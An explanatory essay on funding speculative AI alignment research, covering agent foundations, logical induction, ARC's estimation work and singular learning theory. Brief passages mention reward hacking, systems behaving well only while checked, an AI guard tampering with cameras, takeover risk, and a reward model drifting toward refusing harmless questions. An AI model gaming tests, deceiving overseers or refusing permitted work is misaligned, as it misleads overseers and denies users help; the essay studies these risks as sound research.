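# How Much to Invest in Speculative AI Alignment Research Programmes

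## What are speculative alignment programmes, and what is the funding decision?

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. The problem exists because developers train modern AI systems instead of writing their behaviour line by line. They train a large neural network on text and other data, then adjust it further by rewarding the answers that human raters or automatic graders score highly. The result is a large set of numbers that no engineer can read as a list of goals. Sometimes the network learns to earn the reward without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a system told to fix a bug might find a way to pass the tests without fixing it. A more serious worry is that a system could behave well while people are checking it and differently afterwards.

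How well aligned current AI systems are depends on the standard. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) sets a demanding one, requiring a highly capable system's goals and behaviour to stay acceptably compatible with human values in the worst case, under deliberate attack, and in conditions unlike those of its training. Current systems look better by the standard of everyday use. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), an Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about later ones. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), an essay openly based on intuition, similarly argues that more capable models also do better on several measures of alignment, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

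Most alignment work concerns existing models, and AI companies use much of it. Some researchers have spent years on work further removed from those models. Three of their research programmes (groups of people working over years on shared questions with shared methods) often come up when funders discuss long shots.

Agent foundations is a mostly mathematical programme whose researchers look for exact definitions of concepts such as agency, goals and abstraction. They hope that a theory built on those definitions would let people predict how a system far more capable than humans will behave, and work out how to give it goals that stay fixed.

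Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics, founded by Sumio Watanabe, about models such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings produce the same behaviour. Alignment researchers who work with it hope to explain how training data shape a network's internal structure, and then use that explanation to predict and steer the network's behaviour in untested situations.

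Provable safety research aims to build AI systems whose outputs come with a mathematical proof, or a numerical bound on risk, showing that they meet a written safety specification, given some model of the world. Researchers hope that a checker simple enough to trust could screen a powerful system's outputs before they reach anyone and let through only those that pass.

All three have results of a kind, but none has yet changed how the large companies build their systems.

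### Science before a paradigm

Researchers in these programmes often call their field pre-paradigmatic, a term that goes back to Thomas Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn used "paradigm" for an achievement that everyone in a field recognises and that for a time gives its members model problems and solutions. Newton's *Opticks* did this for eighteenth-century students of light. People who share a paradigm can stop arguing about foundations and work on solving puzzles, which Kuhn called normal science.

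*The Route to Normal Science*, the book's second chapter, describes what comes before normal science. Before Newton, one school of optics thought light was particles given off by bodies, another thought it was a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and a third thought the eye itself sent something out. Writers felt obliged to rebuild the subject from scratch, chose which observations to explain, and argued with the other schools as much as they described nature.

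Early electricity is Kuhn's fuller case. Some experimenters treated attraction and friction as basic and explained repulsion as a mechanical rebound. Others treated attraction and repulsion as equally basic. Both groups had trouble explaining conduction, which Stephen Gray had only recently discovered. A third group thought electricity was a fluid that runs through conductors, which explained conduction well but many attractions and repulsions badly. Because they believed in a fluid, several of them tried to bottle it, and in the early 1740s at least two investigators independently arrived at the Leyden jar, a device that stores electric charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar did more than any other argument to win electricians over to his theory, even though the theory never quite accounted for the repulsion between two negatively charged bodies. The fluid idea was partial and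 in places plainly inadequate, but it led its holders to study closely one part of the subject that turned out to be important. Nothing in this history would have helped a patron in 1735 choose the fluid theorists over the others.

In the 1962 preface to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn already called his division of a field's history into before and after its first paradigm "much too schematic", since each of the early schools has something much like a paradigm of its own. In a 1969 postscript, he gave up the idea that a field matures by acquiring its first paradigm and argued that it matures when the kind of paradigm changes. A mature field's paradigm identifies challenging puzzles, supplies clues to their solution and more or less guarantees that a clever practitioner will succeed. Whether alignment has a paradigm of this kind is a much better test than whether its researchers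 share any methods, which they clearly do.

### The dispute over the label

Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short note by a group that works on agent foundations, applies the label because the field has no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods for making progress, although people broadly agree on the cluster of problems that need a paradigm. This is why so many of the group's research questions are about defining a concept or resolving a confusion, whereas a physicist's would be about measuring something. According to *Disagreements about alignment*, researchers do not share the foundational assumptions behind one another's programmes, so they may not agree even on which programmes could work in principle. Kuhn's early schools had the same difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* says that they spent much of their intellectual energy arguing over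 fundamentals, which made progress hard, though not impossible, even inside a single school.

Critics within alignment research think the label "pre-paradigmatic" fits a few websites better than it fits the field as a whole. They see it constantly on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum, which are closely connected discussion sites, and in courses and research plans from the same circles, but almost nowhere else. Elsewhere, they say, people use existing frameworks to design alignment mechanisms. The critics also suspect that the label is convenient. Some funders have said they want pre-paradigmatic research, which gives their grantees a reason to keep their work that way, and researchers who believe every existing paradigm is fundamentally flawed have an excuse not to read other people's papers. The critics base their claim about who uses the label on their own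 reading, not on a count, but the working paradigms they point to are real. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes one of them, "model organisms" research, in which experimenters build toy environments that make misalignment easy to study, much as biologists use fruit flies. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that lots of alignment research "looks like normal science" to him.

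The Alignment Journal is now open for submissions and has several theorists on its boards, including Vanessa Kosoy and Dan Murfet. Kuhn listed specialist journals among the things that usually arrive with a field's first paradigm, but he limited the remark to the period before such things acquired a prestige of their own, so the journal's existence is only weak evidence of a paradigm.

The reply to the critics begins with conceptual alignment research, which Carlsmith distinguishes from empirical research. The main way to test conceptual work is for people to think about it, and he regards that test as comparatively weak. People disagree about which existing alignment research is any good. Agent foundations is almost wholly conceptual. The other two programmes are only partly conceptual, since singular learning theory yields quantities that researchers can measure in a real network, and a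 computer can check a proof. But people can still only think about whether the measured quantity has anything to do with dangerous behaviour, or whether the specification in the proof captures what anyone means by "safe".

A second reply is that the working paradigm for present models may not carry over to far more capable ones. This depends on whether developers will be able to fail and try again. Transformer reports that fewer people now think alignment must succeed on the first attempt. It quotes the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who thinks the problem is much less hard than it once looked because developers can get it wrong repeatedly, survive, and learn from the failures. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist, still fears that there will be too little time for that. Navaie is closer to Yudkowsky on this point, and argues that nobody can ethically test a system to failure when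 the failure might be a catastrophe for civilisation. The speculative programmes are worth less if Garriga-Alonso is right, because ordinary experimental work may then solve most of the problem. If he is wrong, a theory that holds before anyone can run the experiment becomes very valuable.

So the label fits conceptual work on future systems but describes much of the rest of alignment research poorly. In either case, a funder should give it little weight, because a field can lack a paradigm and still be full of programmes that will never produce one.

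### What low traction can mean

A programme has traction when people outside it use or build on its results. Agent foundations, singular learning theory and provable safety have little traction so far, and at least three quite different conditions could cause this.

A programme may lack traction because its idea is wrong. Jean-Antoine Nollet was the most influential researcher on electricity in continental Europe in the mid-eighteenth century, but by Franklin's account he lived to be the last of his sect apart from one pupil. More time or better reviewers would not have saved his theory. It also had plenty of traction for years, so traction is not strong evidence that an idea is right.

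A programme may lack results because its idea is still early. Before the Leyden jar, the theorists who treated electricity as a fluid could explain conduction well but not a list of other effects, and a patron could reasonably have stopped funding them. A programme in this condition needs time and modest support. But a programme can be called early however long it goes without results. The claim can be refuted only if the programme's members name a result they expect and roughly when they expect it.

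In other cases, the results may already exist but be hard for outsiders to judge. Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it. Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can examine the book, or can look at who the professors who wrote it are, how they worked and whether they were trying to get it right. A funder who doesn't know the mathematics can only evaluate the process, which means relying on reputations and the opinions of other specialists. These programmes have few such specialists, and they tend to be colleagues of the applicant.

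Outside checking is scarce in alignment generally. In a small pilot, Navaie coded ten alignment papers for several markers of good practice. One marker was whether the paper cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, and none of the ten did. The sample is so small that the true share could still be as high as about 28 per cent, and Navaie did all the coding alone. Four of the papers concerned training from human feedback, three safety testing, two interpretability and one robustness, so they came from the part of the field whose results are supposed to be visible. Results can evidently be visible without being verified, so a funder who compares a speculative programme with an established one is comparing two things that few disinterested people have checked.

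These conditions call for different responses. A funder should stop paying for a wrong idea, and should spend little on an early one while waiting for it to develop. When outsiders cannot judge the work, it makes sense to pay for people who can. The Alignment Journal takes a small step in this direction by paying its reviewers and publishing a review summary with every paper. In practice the conditions also overlap, and a wrong idea survives longest where it is hard to judge.

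### The decision

The funder may be a foundation, a government agency or an AI company. It has a fixed budget for alignment and chooses how much goes to programmes with visible results and how much to speculative ones. The choice covers people as well as money, since a mathematician working on agent foundations is not testing models. Because the funder is dividing a budget, it doesn't have to declare any programme sound or worthless. It decides again each year, by which time it will have some signal, meaning evidence from the early, cheap work about whether a programme is promising. The signal can make an unpromising programme look promising, or the reverse.

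There may also be a deadline after which an alignment result comes too late to use. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview from November, suggests that it could be close. Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gives a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He also thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control such a system. These are one expert's estimates, and they give a funder conflicting reasons. Slow theoretical work would have very little time to produce results, but there is also no reason here to think that any approach already under way is sufficient.

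AE Studio, a software consultancy that moved into alignment research, argues that the field should make many bets because it is "still-probably-preparadigmatic". Its reasoning is that researchers have explored only a small part of the possible approaches, and the dominant ones may be the best only among similar approaches, so it makes sense to pursue a varied set of neglected ones. This is a fair argument for funding some work outside the dominant programmes, but it doesn't establish how much to spend, and it supports bad neglected ideas as much as good ones unless someone can tell them apart.

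The plainest argument on the other side is that a speculative programme will probably fail. That can be true without deciding anything. The expected value of a grant is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together. Take some invented numbers. A million dollars given to a programme with visible results has a 60 per cent chance of producing an improvement worth 10 units, and otherwise produces nothing:

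0.60 × 10 = 6

The same million given to a speculative programme has a 2 per cent chance of producing a result worth 500 units, and otherwise produces nothing:

0.02 × 500 = 10

The speculative grant fails forty-nine times in fifty and is still the better buy.

The same calculation can also favour the other grant. With a 1 per cent chance of success, the speculative grant is worth 5 units, which is less than the other grant; the two break even at 1.2 per cent. Halving the value of success from 500 to 250 has the same effect as halving the probability, and so does a deadline that makes half of the possible successes too late to use. Nobody can look at an unproven theory and tell a 1 per cent chance from a 2 per cent one. The relevant probability is also the chance that this particular million makes the difference between success and failure, which is smaller than the chance that the programme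 succeeds, because some of the work would go ahead without the grant.

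## What have agent foundations and related theory produced?

Agent foundations researchers are looking for definitions that do not depend on how a particular system is built. They take the theory of computation as their model. Alan Turing defined computable functions in 1936, before electronic computers existed, and the limits he proved have held for every computer built since. A proof about anything that pursues goals and reasons well would likewise cover AI systems that nobody has built yet.

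In the textbook definition, an ideal agent assigns a probability to every claim, updates those probabilities on evidence and picks the action with the highest expected value. The definition also assumes unlimited time to think, which no real system has, and much of the field's work is an attempt to repair it.

### Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory can represent uncertainty about the world, such as the result of a coin toss nobody has looked at, but not uncertainty about mathematics. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, for example, then in formal logic that fact follows from 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability make a consequence at least as probable as whatever it follows from, so an ideal reasoner would have to be as sure of that digit as of 1 + 1 = 2 before doing any calculation.

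*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaced the ideal with a standard that a computer could meet. It treats the probability of a mathematical sentence as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75 per cent. A slow process publishes proved theorems day by day, and traders buy and sell at the posted prices. Each trader is a program that must produce its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

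A trader's possible gains and losses come from valuing its shares in every way that the theorems published so far allow. The trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains have no limit. A sequence of prices is a logical inductor if no such trader can exploit it.

Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked about $5 by then. Every later share costs 50 cents and is worth $1. A logical inductor cannot keep that price, because the trader's profit would grow without limit.

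Prices must also be consistent with the relations between sentences that nobody will ever settle. For example, it may be provable that at least one of two sentences is true, even though neither can be proved. A trader buys ten shares of one at 20 cents and ten of the other at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the process publishes the proof that at least one is true, the twenty shares are together worth at least $10, although nobody will ever know which ten pay.

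Self-referential sentences could break the scheme. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Traders should buy it below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or more. A trader that could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would trade at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously with prices, which guarantees that somewhere between the prices at which a trader buys and those at which it sells, there is a price at which it does nothing. Their algorithm combines a growing list of traders into one "supertrader" and relies on the same fact to post prices each day at which the supertrader makes no trades.

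Most of the guarantees are proved by imagining a failure and describing a trader who would profit from it. If the price of some sentence kept swinging below p − ε and back above p + ε, a trader could buy low, sell high and make at least 2ε on every swing. So the prices of a logical inductor must settle down. Similar arguments show that the final prices are logically consistent, and that if a program can efficiently list a series of theorems, the market comes to price each one highly by the time it is listed, however hard it is to prove. If the digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows. A logical inductor also comes to trust its future prices over its present ones without running into the usual paradoxes. Philosophers and logicians had been listing such requirements separately since at least 1950, and deriving so many from a single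 condition was a real achievement.

Garrabrant and colleagues nevertheless call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses computing power inefficiently and does not prioritise which questions to think about. Its guarantees hold in the limit, or with poor bounds on convergence time, so an engineer could not use the theorems to work out how good the prices are on day 1,000. A logical inductor also has no goals and takes no actions. It supplies one part of a theory of agents, an account of good reasoning when time to think is limited.

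### Natural latents and the learning-theoretic agenda

John Wentworth and David Lorell study whether the concepts of a very different mind would translate into human ones. Their central definition, the natural latent, is a summary of several pieces of data that meets two conditions. First, once someone knows the summary, learning some of the pieces doesn't help them predict the others. Second, they can still work out the summary if any one piece is missing. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium roughly meets both conditions. Once the temperature is known, observing the molecules in one corner of the box doesn't help predict those in another, and a thermometer gives the same reading in either corner.

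In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell proved that if two agents make the same predictions about the data and one of them uses a natural latent, the other can compute that latent from any summary of its own that makes the pieces of the data independent. A version of the theorem allows for small errors. The result would matter a great deal for reading an AI system's internal concepts if the concepts people care about are natural latents, but the theorem does not show whether "harm" or "honesty" is one.

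Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda addresses another unrealistic assumption. The usual proofs that a learner will do well require the true environment to be among its hypotheses, which is impossible when the environment is larger than the learner and contains it. Kosoy's alternative, infra-Bayesianism, lets a hypothesis be a set of probability distributions, so that it can describe some features of the world and leave the rest unspecified. The agent then picks the policy with the best worst-case expected result across the set. In 2025 Alexander Appel and Kosoy proved bounds on regret, the gap between the learner's reward and the best policy's, for a broad class of decision problems with hypotheses of this kind. The bounds are a real result in learning theory, but they are still far from a method for training a language model.

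### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute leaves theory

Garrabrant and his co-authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which did more than any other organisation to establish agent foundations. The institute made mathematical research its main focus in 2013. In 2017 it added a largely unpublished engineering effort to find ways to build AI systems that are easier to understand than deep neural networks. By the end of 2020 its leaders judged that this effort had "largely failed", meaning that they no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work.

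In January 2024 the institute put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its leaders thought that alignment research, including their own, was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that governments would have to halt the development of the most advanced AI. The agent foundations researchers left later that year.

The 2020 verdict and the 2024 decision are discouraging evidence for a funder, because the people who knew the programme best had worked on it for about ten years and did not expect another ten to produce a usable method soon enough. This evidence does not refute any theorem, since the verdict was about the engineering effort and the decision was about speed.

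### Matching random sampling

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit with no general theory of agents, are trying to find a way to calculate from a network's weights how often it will behave in a given way, without having to observe the behaviour. They want this because the behaviour that matters most may be very rare.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the advantage with a hypothetical AI system that causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸, so a tester would need about 10¹⁸ random inputs to see it once. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, using about three million inputs in all, and multiply the estimates.

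The centre's conjecture, the matching sampling principle, sets a minimum standard for such methods. Running a network on N random inputs and averaging the outputs gives an expected squared error of

Var / N

where Var is the variance of the output. According to the conjecture, for every type of network there is an algorithm that does at least as well in about the same computing time, provided that it receives the weights and an explanation of the network's structure that is not much longer than the weights themselves. In the first version the explanation could simply state the answer. The current version closes this loophole by making the algorithm answer many randomly chosen questions with the same explanation.

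The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", a word that the centre has not defined formally. Roughly, the algorithm may never assume that a network's outputs on unexamined inputs resemble its outputs on examined ones. Suppose that an algorithm has tried a hundred inputs to a network, that all of them gave an output of 1, and that it has no other information about the network. A sampler would estimate the average output as 1. A mechanistic algorithm that started from an estimate of 0 would count the hundred known outputs and keep its estimate of 0 for every other input. This counterintuitive rule guards against a system that behaves well on the inputs people examine but badly on others.

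A tiny network with invented weights shows how the calculation goes. It has two inputs, x and y, drawn independently from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). Two hidden units each take a weighted sum of the inputs and replace any negative result with zero:

a = max(0, 0.6x + 0.8y)

b = max(0, −1.2x + 0.5y)

The output is a − 0.5b. The sum inside a has a standard deviation of 1, and the sum inside b has a standard deviation of 1.3. Replacing the negative values of a normal variable with mean 0 by 0 gives an average of about 0.4 times the standard deviation, so a averages 0.40 and b averages 0.52. The average output is therefore 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.14. This is exact apart from rounding and doesn't require running the network. Estimating the average from a hundred random inputs would typically give an error of about 0.07, half the true value.

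A second hidden layer makes the average harder to estimate. Suppose that the network also replaces a negative value of a − 0.5b with zero. The value of a − 0.5b does not follow a bell curve, because a and b are each exactly zero half the time. Treating it as a normal variable with the right mean and variance gives an average of 0.37, but the true average is 0.33. Averaging over about 200 random inputs would be as accurate. To improve on the estimate, the algorithm must also track how the distribution departs from a bell curve. It uses cumulants, a series of statistics that starts with the mean and variance and goes on to measure skew and joint dependence among several units. In a very wide network, each unit adds up many small contributions, which brings the sums closer to a bell curve, so a few cumulants can describe them well.

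Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, turned this into a theorem about multilayer perceptrons, a basic kind of neural network, with random weights. For a fixed number of layers and high enough accuracy, their method needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used the cut-off at zero from the example above. At a width of 256 units, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

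The method is especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. Wu and colleagues tested it on networks with four hidden layers, using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples would take. It estimated probabilities near two in a million with a relative error under 30 per cent. That many random samples would usually include no such event.

All of these networks had random weights. The centre has achieved far less with trained networks, whose weights have acquired structure. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to copy another one, the method was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because its guarantees no longer hold once the weights stop being random. *Competing with sampling* reports substantial but incomplete progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where only the layer after it is trained. Even in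 these networks, tracking the first few cumulants may fail, because the largest ones may come later in the series. *Low probability estimation*, by Jacob Hilton's team at the centre, reports that in language models with one to four layers, examining the internals worked better than naive sampling but worse than cleverer methods of choosing test inputs.

### The 2026 return

Paul Christiano founded the centre, left to work for the US government, and came back as executive director in 2026. The case for his return describes the centre's work as an ambitious bet and gives a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Someone would then need a different approach at a chaotic time, with little attention to spare. Much of the thinking for that approach could happen now. AI systems might help with the theory later, but perhaps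 not quickly or reliably enough to make early work pointless.

The bet is that every behaviour of a neural network has an explanation, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network was. The centre's leadership thinks the first claim is very likely and the second is less likely than not. It sees about a 10 per cent chance of achieving the most ambitious goals in time, and expects a few years of work to lower the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for example from 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent.

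If the whole benefit came from the 10 per cent chance of full success, those numbers imply that success would have to remove about a fifth of the risk, after allowing for what would have happened without the centre. That is plausible for a method that worked, and the required reduction would be lower if the work also produced smaller benefits along the way. The 10 per cent estimate has much weaker support, because it is an insider's judgement with no base rate behind it.

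Christiano returned to theory even though he thinks time may be short. In September, Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the full automation of AI research could take anywhere from several months to several years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute treated a close deadline as a reason to leave theory, whereas he treats it as a reason to hurry, partly because he is betting on one technical claim that could visibly fail within a year.

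### Objections from inside

The centre's own blog directs readers to a critical series of posts by David Matolcsi, a former researcher there. His main worry is about facts that a network absorbed from its data. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because people do, and nothing inside the network explains why a man of that name became president. Researchers explaining the model have to take such facts as given. But if they can do that, they might also take "the model behaves well when asked to" as given, and their explanation would then be useless for detecting deception.

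A related objection is that an algorithm rewarded for deep explanations could waste effort on facts the model doesn't know. A model might know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without knowing that gravity accounts for both. The algorithm could spend its whole budget rediscovering Newton's law of gravity and never reach the part of the network that matters. Some explanations also have to rest on someone's purpose. We can reasonably say that a shop has food because its staff are competent and their job is to stock the shelves. But if we say that cameras show a safe diamond because an AI guard is good at making them show one, that explanation fits both a guard that protects the diamond and one that tampers with the cameras.

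The centre had better answers in 2026 than when Matolcsi left in January 2025. It now holds that everything a network computes has an explanation, and that only facts about the outside world count as given. On this view, it should be possible to work out mechanistically how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning, instead of accepting the queen's value as a brute fact. Among facts about the world, simpler ones would rank higher, which counts against "this model always behaves well", a claim about as complicated as the model itself. The centre's answer to the budget problem is a single explanation, about as large as the network, that would describe the network's structure as a whole. The estimating algorithm would handle unimportant details, and it can use more computation when more accuracy is needed.

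These replies make the programme clearer by making it more ambitious, because the centre can no longer blame messy data if it cannot explain a network doing pure computation. But the replies are plans, and they depend almost entirely on a step that nobody has completed. They also only partly answer the objection about purposes. If an AI system builds another AI system, the method offers no guarantee about the second one, and the centre accepts this.

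### What would count as progress

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Michael Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, acknowledges that the centre does not fully understand a single non-trivial case in which an algorithm uses a description of a network's structure to improve an estimate. He writes that good toy examples would be "a huge win" and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

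A public contest is a more modest test. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* promises at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates on random networks, starting with eight hidden layers and a width of 256, a setting where the centre's own methods do poorly. Entrants may use any technique, and the organisers encourage them to use language models. A winning method that avoids sampling would be evidence for the principle, and one that relies on sampling would be mild evidence against it. Neither result would be much evidence about trained networks, which AIcrowd, the contest's host, calls the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

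A more convincing result would be an algorithm that estimates the average output of a small, ordinarily trained network at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computation. The algorithm could use a record of the training run, and probably would have to. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from running it, so the finished weights alone may not be enough. The algorithm would then have to predict a failure on unfamiliar inputs before anyone had seen it. The centre's leadership expects that, if the bet is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months, so a funder could ask to see the result on a trained network in 2027.

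Logical induction, natural latents and infra-Bayesianism have no comparable test. Researchers could test natural latents by predicting in advance which concepts two separately trained networks will share. They could test logical induction by trying to build a version that gives useful guarantees after a realistic amount of computation.

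## What has singular learning theory produced?

Singular learning theory also began as pure mathematics, but its researchers have used it to make and test predictions about real models. The evidence for the programme is much better than it was three years ago, although nobody has yet turned the theory into a working safety tool.

### Why neural networks are singular

A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Every setting of a straight line's slope and height gives a different line, but many settings of a neural network's parameters give the same behaviour. For example, if a hidden unit replaces negative sums with zero, doubling every weight going into it and halving every weight coming out of it leaves the network's output unchanged. If the outgoing weights are all zero, the incoming weights can take any values without affecting the output.

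Statisticians call a model regular if different parameters always give different predictions and every small change in the parameters has a measurable effect. Other models, including neural networks, are singular. Classical statistics mostly assumes regular models, so it misjudges how complex a neural network is. Watanabe spent decades using algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations, to work out what replaces the classical results.

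The replacement depends on a volume. Suppose that training has reached a setting where the loss, a measure of how badly the network predicts its data, is lower than anywhere nearby. Now take all the nearby settings whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks too, roughly as

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. A low coefficient means the parameters have a lot of room to move without making the predictions worse.

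For example, if a model has two parameters, u and v, and its extra loss is K(u,v) = u² + v², the settings with K below ε form a disc of radius √ε. The disc's area is πε, so λ = 1. The same reasoning gives λ = d/2 for a regular model with d parameters.

If the extra loss is instead K(u,v) = (u + v)², only the sum of the parameters matters. The settings with K below ε form a strip along the line u + v = 0. Within a fixed neighbourhood, the strip's length hardly depends on ε and its width is proportional to ε^(1/2), so its area is also proportional to ε^(1/2). The value of λ is therefore 1/2 rather than 1, which means the two-parameter model is only as complex as a model with one parameter.

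### Why the coefficient matters

A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for every parameter setting and updates it on n training examples. The update multiplies each setting's probability by e^(−nL), where L is the setting's average loss per example, and then rescales the total to 1. Settings whose loss is much more than 1/n above the local minimum lose nearly all their weight. The settings that keep their weight fill a volume of about (1/n)^λ, so the total probability around a solution is roughly proportional to

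e^(−nL) × n^(−λ)

Minus the logarithm of this quantity is the free energy:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

Watanabe's full formula adds a much smaller term in log log n and a remainder that stays bounded. Solutions with lower free energy are more probable. In a regular model, where λ = d/2, each parameter adds half of log n to the free energy, which is the classical penalty for complexity.

The odds of solution A against solution B follow directly:

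e^(n(L_B − L_A)) × n^(λ_B − λ_A)

If both solutions have the same loss, the first factor is 1 and the solution with the lower coefficient is more probable. With 1,000 examples and invented coefficients of 10 and 12, it is about 1,000², or a million, times as probable as the other.

A more complex solution can still be favoured if it predicts better. Suppose the solution with coefficient 12 has a loss lower by 0.01 per example. With 1,000 examples, the simpler solution is still favoured by about 45 to one. With 10,000, the more accurate one is favoured by an enormous margin, because nL grows much faster than log n. A learner of this kind should therefore learn simple, rough solutions first and replace them with complex, accurate ones later.

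### From theorem to measurement

Most alignment researchers had not worked with singular learning theory before 2023. *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023* (Lin, 2023) announced a two-week meeting that June, which introduced Watanabe's work as a promising approach to alignment. Timaeus, a non-profit set up to develop the idea, launched in October. Its first progress report, in February 2024, listed two basic doubts: whether anyone could estimate the theory's quantities in large enough networks, and whether its predictions held for realistic models.

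Nobody can directly measure a volume in a billion dimensions, so Edmund Lau and colleagues sample parameters near the trained ones instead. Starting from the trained parameters, they run ordinary training with added random noise and a pull back towards the start. They then multiply the average rise in loss by a known constant. Each direction in which the loss rises steeply adds about a half to the result, while flat directions add nothing, so the total approximates λ.

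By early 2025, Timaeus had reported that small transformers, the type of network behind language models, learn in stages that match particular patterns in the data. Changes in the coefficient revealed some boundaries between stages that did not show in the loss. In one experiment on a regression task, transformers first learned a general solution and later switched to a memorised one that fitted the training tasks better. The free-energy formula describes this kind of trade-off between loss and complexity.

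The computation needed to measure larger models also turned out to be manageable. Timaeus found that a few hundred samples often gave consistent estimates, even in models with billions of parameters. Researchers have since applied the methods to language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a reward model with 9 billion. Timaeus cautioned that good predictions about small networks did not establish that the methods would work on frontier models or improve safety.

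### Using the theory to choose training data

The next step was to change what a network learns. A susceptibility measures how much some property of a trained network would change if one training example counted slightly more. To estimate it without retraining the network, researchers vary the parameters randomly, as before, and record both the property and the loss on that example. If the property tends to be high when the loss is low, giving the example more weight should raise the property.

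Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, ran this calculation in reverse. They chose the change they wanted, solved for the weights on the training data that should produce it, and retrained. In January they tested the method on a language model with 3 million parameters, targeting its induction circuit. This circuit is a set of attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between words) that continues repeated phrases. If "the cat" has appeared earlier in a text, the circuit raises the probability of "cat" after the next "the".

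Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find the words most closely tied to the circuit. They then trained 16 new models, giving those words zero, one, two or four times their usual weight in training, with four models at each setting. The circuit almost never formed when the words had zero weight. When they had four times the usual weight, it formed earlier, and the models often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two. This is modest evidence, since one might expect that a model which learns nothing from repeated phrases will not learn to repeat them.

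In their other experiment, which is harder to explain away, small transformers learned to judge whether a string of brackets was correct. Two rules fitted all the training data: the brackets are properly nested, or there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The researchers could tell which rule a model had learned only by testing it on strings they had left out of the training data, such as "))((". After ordinary training, 100 models scored an average of 31 per cent on such strings, because most had learned to count brackets.

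Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find strings that made the nesting rule harder to represent. Most of these strings would be correct without two extra closing brackets at the end. Both rules reject them, so they don't directly indicate which rule to prefer. Yet when Wang and Murfet added more of them, all 100 new models learned to count, and the average score fell to 0.4 per cent. Adding a different set of strings raised it to 50 per cent. These were supposed to make the counting rule harder to represent, but they made both rules easier to represent, especially nesting, so the method had found useful data even though its explanation of why the data worked was wrong.

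In September, *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied the method to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training and tend to prefer long, heavily formatted answers whether or not they are right. The researchers reweighted about 74,500 pairs of answers and retrained a reward model with 9 billion parameters. On comparisons where the wrong answer had the fancier style, accuracy rose from 42.4 to 56.6 per cent, averaged over five runs. It fell by about as much where the right answer had the fancier style, and stayed near 70 per cent where the styles matched. So style affected the model's scores less, but the model became no better at recognising a correct answer.

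The new weights also made the model much more likely to prefer a refusal on harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. On the easiest of these comparisons, accuracy fell by 44 points. Wang and colleagues traced much of the damage to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer was preferred to a short refusal. The method had reduced the weight of those pairs, and restoring it recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy. Being able to trace a fault to particular training data would be valuable in alignment, possibly more so than the gain in accuracy.

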